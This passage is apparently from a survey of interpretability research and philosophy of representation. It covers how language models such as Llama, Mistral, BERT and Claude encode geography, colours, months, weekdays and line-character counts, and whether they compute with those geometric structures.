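*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)*.

If none of 19 random networks matches the trained one's score, *p* is 0.05. If all 19 reach 100%, as the untrained Pythia models did, *p* is 1 even if the trained model also reaches 100%.

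*PhysSAE* (2026) applies a similar standard to probes and sparse autoencoders in networks that solve physical equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of results from five untrained networks and a set of networks trained on other equations. Shuffling a quantity's values across positions would be too weak a control. Physical quantities vary smoothly, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every smooth quantity would pass.

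Comparison with random networks can show that training made a difference, but not that the network learned the proposed algorithm. In the experiment with two formulas, untrained networks often scored above 80% with non-linear maps, while trained networks scored nearly 100% even for the formula they had not learned. The wrong formula could therefore have beaten the random baseline. Ruling it out would require testing both formulas with a map simple enough to distinguish them, as the rotations were.

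## Cities and colours in text-only models: which structure the states stand for

Researchers have read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of language models trained on text alone. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but the word "Paris" does not determine where Paris is, so a language model can learn the location only from other text. The activations may match both the arrangement of cities on the globe and the pattern in which people write about them. A good match with the first could be a by-product of a match with the second.

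### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and works through Meta's pretrained Llama-2 language models and kept the activation for the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from these activations. The table shows how much of the variance the probes explained on new names, using the 70-billion-parameter model.

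| Names | Number | Variable | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 88.5% | 88.4% |
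| Newspaper headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 74.6% | 73.9% |

Asking the model for the coordinates made little difference to the probes, while ten random tokens before the name made them less accurate.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could succeed even if the model knew only which country each place is in. Suppose that for every country *c* the activations contain a direction whose value *m_c* is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A linear probe can then compute

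*latitude = Σ_c lat_c m_c*,

where *lat_c* is the latitude of the middle of the country. It would put every French town at the centre of France and still explain much of the variance, because places in different countries usually lie much farther apart than places in the same one. But the map would be in the probe's weights, which the researcher fitted to real coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing would give 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. What the probes learned therefore carries over to unseen countries, but they tended to put a country in the right direction and at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call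 this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features, and accept that a hierarchy of membership features for continents, regions and countries might explain it.

They also found single neurons that track location or date, and intervened on a few of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. Setting one "time neuron" to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film or book. Setting a "space neuron" to zero worsened the model's predictions most at words like "Europe" in "one of the oldest cities in Europe". The model evidently uses these neurons, but knowing the continent is enough to predict "Europe", so the second result is not evidence that the model uses coordinates.

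### Colour words and colour perception

Two years earlier, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, had asked whether text models capture how similar colours look. They compared the models with CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow, which vision scientists designed so that distances match perceived differences. They used an existing dataset in which 51 people had each named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common terms, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the samples that people gave that name. They then put each term into 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged its activations over those sentences in BERT and in two similar models. Finally, they used RSA to compare the similarities between terms in the models with those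 in CIELAB.

The Kendall correlation for BERT's best layer was 0.24, so the activations and CIELAB agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike. The match is modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. A fitted linear map did much better, explaining 76 percentage points more variance than a control with shuffled colours.

The baselines are more informative than the models because they show that much of the match with colour perception is already present in simple facts about word use. fastText's fixed word vectors had a correlation of 0.23. Vectors that record only which words tend to occur within three words of a colour term reached 0.17, and a linear map from them beat its control by 71 points. Terms that often occur in set phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, so the details of usage also have an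 effect. In preliminary tests, models that had also learned from images or video gave much the same results as the text-only ones.

Geography is similar. Gurnee and Tegmark cite studies from 2009 onwards that recovered rough maps from word counts, though with weaker correlations and only a few hundred well-known cities. One of them, by Louwerse and Benesh, recovered a map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so a map-like arrangement of place names can't by itself show that a system represents real places.

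### How word counts produce a circle of months

In February 2026, a mathematical explanation of these shapes appeared. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words occur near one another. Let *P_i* be the frequency of word *i*, and *P_ij* the frequency with which *i* and *j* occur close together. They define the association between two words as

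*M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)*.

This is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word, and the dot products of these vectors approximate *M*. We can find the word vectors from the eigenvectors of *M*, the lists of numbers that *M* only rescales. Each eigenvector, scaled to length one, gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's entry in that eigenvector times *√λ*, where *λ* is the factor by which *M* rescales the eigenvector.

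Now assume that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January goes with February as strongly as June goes with July. Wikipedia's counts fit this assumption closely. Write *c(d)* for the association at an interval of *d* months, with *c(−d) = c(d)*, and number the months 1 to 12. Consider the list whose entry for month *j* is *cos(2πj/12)*. Multiplying it by *M* gives, for month *i*,

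*Σ_d c(d) cos(2π(i + d)/12)*,

where *d* runs once around the year. Expanding the cosine of the sum gives a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine terms for *d* and *−d* cancel because *c* is the same for both, which leaves

*λ₁ cos(2πi/12)*, where *λ₁ = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πd/12)*.

The list is therefore an eigenvector, and the same argument works for the sine with the same *λ₁*. The squares of the twelve cosines add up to 6, so scaling both lists to length one gives month *i* the coordinates

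*√(λ₁/6) · (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))*.

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. Waves that rise and fall *k* times a year are also eigenvectors, with eigenvalues *λ_k = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/12)*. If the association is 1 at interval zero and halves with each month of separation, *λ₁* is about 1.98, *λ₂* about 0.98 and *λ₃* about 0.61. The yearly circle is the most prominent part of the shape, and the twice-yearly wave bends it into a saddle.

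The same approach yields an open, rippled curve for years, which do not wrap around. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, that curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about them. The calendar has no such kinks, so the vectors match the text in this case, where the text and the calendar differ.

The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude. The coordinates are waves of different lengths, and a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, so the probe only needs the right weights. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association falls off exponentially with distance. The main patterns they predicted agreed well with those in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The proofs cover only word-embedding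 models, so the evidence for language models is the resemblance between the predicted and observed patterns.

### Removing the months' association with one another

Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together. They set every entry for a pair of months in the table of associations to zero, as if months co-occurred only as often as chance predicts. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they deleted no text. Deleting the sentences would have been harsher, since it would also have removed the other words in them. From the edited table they computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left out "May" when looking for the circle because it is also a verb, and the other eleven months still formed a circle in the right order.

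The months' order came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the months recovered the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. Thousands of words vary with the season, so the yearly wave dominates the table, and changing 144 entries hardly affects it.

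This weakens the simplest version of the rival reading, on which the circle only reflects which months people mention together. Karkada and colleagues model the time of year as a hidden variable that influences many words, and its structure appears in the vectors even without the months' own counts. The experiment cannot show whether that variable is the season itself or only the seasonal theme of a passage, because both would affect the same words.

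### From months to chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the result to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as moving every month forward by the same number of places. They proved that if such transformations leave the associations among words unchanged, the structure of the group determines which shapes the word vectors can form. The word counts then determine how prominent each shape is.

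Their new example comes from music. We can shift a chord up or down in pitch, or turn it upside down, and these operations form a group that acts on the 24 major and minor triads. In 371 Bach chorales, a table of associations with exactly this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the actual table. The theory then predicts that the chords form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of related keys, and the chord vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

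The stars are the closest parallel to cities. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models phrases such as "stargazers spot X right beside", replacing X with each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear map from the eight leading principal components recovered positions on the celestial sphere, with best median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Storan and colleagues traced this sphere to text. They built word vectors from four observing guides totalling 131,000 tokens and compared each object's direction with its true direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the activations of Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap.

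But it is unclear what the models do with the sphere. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked gpt-oss-120b directly for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree, although its sphere was the one they could barely read. Other reasoning models in the set did about as well. Answers this accurate cannot come only from a sphere with errors of 12 degrees or more.

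### When a correspondence gives a state its content

Philosophers have structural-correspondence accounts for cases like these. On these accounts, a system of internal states represents a system of things at least partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* adopts the definition by O'Brien and Opie (2004), which requires a homomorphism that pairs each state with a different thing.

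Robert Cummins (1996) is among those who allow the resemblance itself to be what gives a state its content. Most others, including Nicholas Shea and the pair Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, also require the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success. Gładziejewski's version has four conditions, which place cells in a rat's hippocampus illustrate well:

- Similarity: the connections between the cells mirror the layout of the surroundings.
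- Guidance: the rat uses this pattern to choose a route.
- Decoupling: the pattern can guide the rat when it is somewhere else, for instance while it plans a route before moving.
- Error detection: the rat can find out that the pattern was wrong, for instance by meeting a wall where it expected an opening.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) use guidance to answer the worry that content never causes anything. If the resemblance fixes the content, distorting the resemblance changes both the content and the rat's chances of success.

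Facchin accepts these conditions and argues that nothing observed in a brain meets them. He examines single neurons, maps across groups of neurons, and activation spaces, looking for cases where one state corresponds to several things or where a relation among states has no matching relation among the things. His scepticism about activation spaces matters most here because all the evidence about cities and colours comes from them. The first kind of failure is easy to produce in a language model. The United States has 31 Washington Counties, and without context the name yields one activation for all of them.

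That objection counts against a perfect correspondence, but a map with a few ambiguous labels is still usable. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) allow correspondence to be partial. They answer critics such as Facchin by placing content in a network of correspondences instead of a single one. On their view, a mechanism is sensitive to content if it compares information from several sources and detects when they conflict. A language model might do this by checking the usual location of "Paris" against the word "Texas" later in the sentence. Mamak and Miłkowski accept that RSA alone can't fully characterise such a mechanism, so the colour result doesn't settle whether BERT has one.

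### The octopus

Even if a language model exploits its internal geometry, the rat has an advantage over it, because the rat succeeds by reaching a place, while a text-only model only receives and produces text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue from this difference in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually cuts the line and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" to one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means.

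Williams considers whether a structural correspondence could supply the missing connection. The first of his two requirements is that later processing be sensitive to the relations among the states. If neurons happened to differ in hue, and the hues mirrored something in the world, the hues would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. For language models, he cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues. They took a vector from a run in which a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to another run. This often moved the model from "China" to "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

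The second requirement is that the model's success depend on how well its states match the proposed target, and the octopus example raises a problem for meeting it. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. To decide which of these is the model's task, Williams follows Shea and looks at what training reinforced. Pre-training rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings also favours answers because they are true or helpful, which gives the model a task that involves the world.

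Williams does not think that pre-training alone rules out content about the world. A model might first work out the real capital and then adjust its answer to suit the text, for example when continuing the words of someone who is bad at geography. The correspondence with the world would then help explain its success at predicting words. But the model might equally rely on which country names and city names go together in text. The answer therefore depends on how a particular model works, and the octopus argument does not settle it in advance.

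### Separating the map from the text

The origin of a structure does not determine what it represents. A cartographer who has never travelled can still draw a map of the terrain from other people's letters. Abdou and colleagues mention that people blind from birth have a striking grasp of which colours are similar, presumably acquired in large part through language. The derivation from word counts explains how the geometry could arise, but the dispute is about which correspondence explains how the model uses it.

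Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closest to testing this. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from the point the probe associated with its true coordinates. According to Williams, pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it towards that point helped slightly.

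Williams has two criticisms. Both models were only pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the text, not the truth of the answer. They also tested only the correspondence with real geography and didn't compare it with a rival structure based on word use. The choice of question is also a problem, because naming a country requires only the kind of membership feature that worried Gurnee and Tegmark, and the edits could have worked by disturbing that feature.

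Williams proposes editing the geometry of the states in two ways, once towards the real-world structure and once towards the structure of word use, and comparing the effects. The test works only where the two structures differ. "Australia", for example, probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. For cities, we could choose pairs like London and New York, which are far apart but often mentioned together, and pairs of neighbouring towns that are seldom mentioned together. If the model represents where cities are, moving the states towards the true distances should improve its performance more than an equally large move towards how often the names appear together. If it represents how people use the names, the second edit should help more.

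To rule out the possibility that the states represent only country membership, the edits should move a city within its own country, and the questions should depend on distance, such as which of two towns is nearer. The model's mistakes would provide a further test. Suppose the activations place a town too far north, and the model misjudges which places are close to it in the way that position implies. If correcting the position also corrects the answers, then the state misrepresented the town's location, whereas a state that stood only for the use of the town's name might have been accurate.

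## Days of the week in Llama: a circle and whether the model computes with it

The statistics of text can explain why a language model might arrange the months in a circle, but they don't show whether it uses the circle. Suppose a model has to name the month six months after August. If the months lie 30 degrees apart, with January at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Six months is half a turn, and 240 + 180 = 420, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of February. A model that rotated its state like this would need no extra step to go from December to January. But a model could also have the circle and find the answer another way.

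When researchers say a model represents the week as a circle, they may mean that its states for the seven days lie in order around a loop. They may also mean that points on the loop between two days stand for something, or that the model computes with the loop, for instance by rotating along it. Four studies published between May 2024 and October 2026 support these three claims to very different degrees.

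### How Engels and colleagues found the circle

In 2024 many researchers assumed that a language model encodes each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They counted a feature only if no rotation could split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog.

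Engels and colleagues' search relied on a side effect of sparse autoencoders. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but both would be active for nearly every point on it, and the training penalises having many directions active at once. An autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each active on a short stretch. The researchers took about 25,000 directions from an autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2, sorted them into 1,000 clusters of similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. The activations rebuilt from one cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle, those from another showed the months, and those from a third showed the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked all the clusters by how hard they were to split, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th.

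A model can have the circle without being able to compute with it. GPT-2 has the circle, but it correctly completed only 8 of 49 sentences like "Two days from Monday is", when guessing would give 7.

### Moving a day to another place on the circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B got 31 and 29 of the weekday sentences right, and 125 and 143 of 144 similar ones about months, so Engels and colleagues used these two models for interventions. They took the activations at the token for the day, kept the five principal components, and fitted a linear map that sends day *k* to the point

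*(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))*.

To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle. They also replaced the rest of the activation, outside the circle's plane, with its average over all the prompts, so that it carried no other trace of Monday to later layers. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a sentence about Thursday.

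Because the researchers fitted this map to the names of the days, they repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane the autoencoder had found. They subtracted the new answer's score from the old answer's, so a successful edit gives a negative number. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they used the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's still worked (−2.32), but the fitted one did not (0.03).

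The position in the plane therefore encodes the day, and later layers use it. This meets the information condition and the use condition for the state, but it does not show that later layers use the circular arrangement. A later layer could also tell the days apart if the seven points were arranged in any other pattern on the plane.

Engels and colleagues also placed Mistral's state at many other positions, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. They conclude that the model uses the angle to determine the day. But they recorded only the model's top answer at each position, so the map of the plane would look much the same if the model had seven separate states and assigned each position to the one nearest in angle.

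They also examined the last token, where the model gives its answer. In layer 25 of Mistral, they saw no circle until they subtracted the part of each activation that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately, which left a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the model might find the answer by combining angles, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do.

### Distances between activations and distances between answers

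In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token, at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They averaged the model's output probabilities in the same way, with one entry for each day and one for all other words, and drew a second curve through those averages.

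To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* are, they used the Hellinger distance,

*d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖*,

where *√p* is the list of the square roots of the probabilities. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no outcome has a positive probability in both. Suppose the model always gives the right day 80% and each of its neighbours 10%. The probabilities for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.66 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.95, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. If the model were always certain, every two days would be 1 apart and the outputs would not form a circle. The circle in the outputs therefore comes from the small probabilities of wrong answers. As Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, explains, when Llama answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday a higher probability than Thursday.

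Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations gave lower correlations, 0.89 and 0.53. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric.

This isometry links activations to the model's behaviour, not to the calendar. If Llama had put Thursday next to Sunday in both its activations and its answers, the correlation could have been just as high. Only the order of the days, which is correct on both curves, links them to the calendar. A correlation of 0.99 is also easier to get than it seems, because any two loops with the days in the same order and at fairly even intervals will have well-correlated distances. And most of the points the researchers compared came from the curves they had drawn, not from averages of real activations. For weekdays,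 they added four points along the curve between every pair of days, which made up 84 of the 91 points.

The interventions are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the state along the activation curve in 50 steps, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the outputs were much further from those the model normally produces (0.93 against 0.34 on their measure for weekdays). They also searched for activations that would move the output smoothly from one day to another, and the paths they found resembled the activation curve more closely than a straight line did.

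But at layer 28, the model has only a few layers left to turn the last token's state into probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would already have worked out the answer, and they say they changed its outputs, not the intermediate steps. Their results are about how Llama expresses an answer and provide little evidence about the computation that produces it.

### Six plus eight is fourteen

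Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, worked backwards from the output with distributed alignment search to learn how the same model finds the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months at the last token changed the answer as predicted in over 93% of cases. Just after it, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer itself now worked 85% of the time. Llama evidently combines the two inputs in this feed-forward part.

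If the model calculated the answer by rotating along the circle of months, that circle should be present. Feucht and colleagues found it at the month's own token across many layers, but at the last token, where the calculation happens, their probe could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

What they found at layer 18 was an ordinary sum. August is the eighth month, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Swaps between two kinds of prompt support this:

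- When they copied the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February". Such swaps worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without any intervention.
- When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the expected sum, if we count answers that were 100 too high, and none produced a month.

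The states for the sums 3 and 15 also stayed distinct, although both lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward part, perform most of this computation. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the others in that part of the layer instead, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group tracks the remainder of the sum after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. If the sum is 14, for example, the remainder is 4 after division by 5 and 14 after division by 20. Remainders repeat as the sum increases, so each group's output lies on its own circle. Llama thus computes with circles, but their periods come from the decimal number system rather than the calendar.

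Llama's mistakes fit this account. On questions that added as many as 24 months, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the answer fell in a later year. Some of that gap may come from the larger numbers involved, but rotation would treat four months after January and four months after November in the same way. Mistakes of a single month don't help to decide between the two methods, because they could come from rotating slightly too far or from a sum that was off by one. In the tests by Engels and colleagues, 18 of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months were of this kind.

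The swaps also help to locate mistakes, as the error condition requires. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues copied the states from wrongly answered questions like this one into addition problems, Llama gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases the state for the sum was accurate and Llama went wrong in converting the sum to a month (here June), so a misrepresented month does not explain the mistake.

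The results for weekdays are less consistent, perhaps because weekdays have no standard numbering. The swaps worked best with Monday numbered 5, while steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0. Both results are consistent with a model that tracks mainly the last digit, because counting up from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10 and the next Monday 12, which end in 0 and 2. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand the numbering, and they did not study how Llama turns a sum into a day or month. They tested only one model and only questions that count forwards.

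### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through the states for the seven days also passes through points between them, which the model may never use. Engels and colleagues found the states at the corners of a heptagon, with none in between. They then tried phrases such as "very late on Monday" in Mistral and found that these moved the state for Monday slightly towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle might represent time continuously.

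If the variable has only seven separate values, any assignment of vectors to them is mathematically continuous, so the continuous correspondence hypothesis discussed for GPT-2's years would hold automatically. Continuity becomes a substantive requirement if the variable also has values between the days, such as Monday evening. Inputs with those values should then produce activations on the parts of the circle between the days, and moving an activation along those parts should change the model's behaviour as the intermediate values would.

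Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. In sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the layer 2 state at the day's token around the ring at a constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the centre like spokes.

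Earlier studies had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the minima suggest that the ring contains only seven normal states. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them for changes along the ring, but only 1.12 times as sensitive for changes in all directions together. The ratios for GPT-2 XL were 1.34 and 1.01. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes these stable regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. Part of the pattern also comes from the names of the days as possible outputs, though seven peaks remained when the researchers excluded those words.

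Their test of time of day does not depend on that assumption. They gave Llama unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and worked out the hour it predicted. Moving the state for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change off the ring, along the average difference between early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day at that token, but in a different direction.

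They also reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the clock times did.

A point between two days might instead indicate uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. As the sentences became less certain, the states moved towards the centre of the ring, ending 21% to 27% closer to it at an even split. They stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days rather than moving around the ring. For neighbouring days, the two groups of states overlapped too much to separate cleanly,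 so the evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart. The researchers read the states at the full stop ending each sentence, which may not have been the best place to look, because in ordinary web text the ring had shrunk to about a tenth of its size at positions after the day's name.

For the last test, the researchers collected tens of thousands of web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. The states for a single day were scattered widely enough to fill the gaps between days, which at first seemed to support a continuous ring. To remove the effect that the preceding text had on all the days alike, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven states. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters, because the preceding text had mostly moved the whole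 ring without turning it.

These excerpts all ended in one of the seven day names, so they could not reveal other words that lie between the days. Engels and colleagues had found such words in Mistral, where "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These words have intermediate meanings, but they are better evidence for a few additional states than for a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are discrete, so their result may not carry over to a variable like colour.

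### Fitting the four studies together

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we compare where in the model each team looked.

| Study | Main model | State examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Day or month token, early layers | Later layers use the position in the plane |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token, layer 28 | Distances along the curve match distances between outputs |
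| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Last token, layer 18 | The model adds ordinary numbers |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Day token, layer 2 | Seven states with little between them |

Gupta and colleagues compared two of these places using Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Moving the state at the day's token in layer 2 changed the output in steps, while moving the state at the last token in layer 28 changed the output smoothly. They explain that later layers can amplify some differences and suppress others, and that few layers remain after layer 28 to do this. A smooth response near the output is therefore weak evidence that the model's own states form a continuum.

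They also measured how often steering produced the right answer at each layer. Steering at the day's token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. At the last token, steering never worked before layer 18 but succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. This matches the account by Feucht and colleagues, in which the starting day moves to the last token and enters the sum at layer 18. Llama's late circle of answers also fits this account, and it appears at a similar depth to the one Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral. The late circle is probably a product of the calculation, and its presence is not evidence that the model calculated by rotation.

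All four studies found that the days lie in order around a loop, at the day's token or at the answer. The only evidence for a continuum between the days is the smooth steering at layer 28, and the points it passes through come from a fitted curve. At that layer, a state halfway between two answers divides the probability between them, but none of these experiments shows that Llama produces such states on its own. Wurgaft and colleagues found a different pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they made weekday questions harder by adding more days, the states formed a series of separate circles, one for each range of numbers. The answers became less certain from one circle to the next, so uncertainty in that model seems to vary between circles rather than along any one of them.

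Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the model does not compute with the circle of months when it does arithmetic. Later layers use the state for August because it carries the information that the month is August, which they treat as 8. September's position next to August on the circle has no known role in the sum. A state can therefore meet the use condition even when the computation does not use its relations to other states.

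The circle might still matter for other tasks. To say whether March is closer to May or to October, a model could compare distances on the circle or subtract numbers again. Researchers could test this by moving the state for March part of the way towards October. If the model uses distances, it should gradually become less likely to answer May. If it has separate states for the months, nothing should change until the moved state is close enough to another month's state that the model treats it as that month.

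## Character counts in Claude: a curve the model computes with

Llama's circle of months plays no known part in its arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, also uses a curve to represent a number, the count of characters already in the current line of text, but in this case the curve's shape helps to produce the answer. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude uses this count to determine where to break a line.

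### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. People can see at a glance whether a word will fit, but Claude receives only a sequence of tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

Suppose the line width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so Claude should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only 4 and fits. Claude has to infer the width, because the text doesn't include it, from the earlier lines, each of which ended because the next word would have been too long.

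Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### A curve in six dimensions

Claude's layer 2 activations, averaged for each character count from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance in these averages. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicted the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variance. Linear probes can recover position along many curves, so this result doesn't show that Claude encodes the count along a single direction.

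The first clue to the curve came from features in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten features track the count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters. At most counts, two are active together. The features tile the line much as place cells tile a rat's surroundings, and their ranges widen as the count grows. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

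### Why the curve bends

The model rescales activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, so two counts are easy to tell apart only if their vectors point in clearly different directions. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line, their directions would span less than 180 degrees however long the line was, and neighbours would be less than 1.2 degrees apart on average, compared with 2.4 degrees on a circle.

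With more dimensions, the curve can be longer still. As an idealised example, give count *c* the angle *θ = 2πc/150* and the vector

*v(c) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3*.

Every vector still has length one, but neighbours are now 5.2 degrees apart because the faster waves change more with each character. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate neighbours even further, but it would require 150 dimensions.

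The extra bends have a side effect. If two counts are an angle *φ* apart, the similarity of their vectors is

*g(φ) = (cos φ + cos 2φ + cos 3φ) / 3*.

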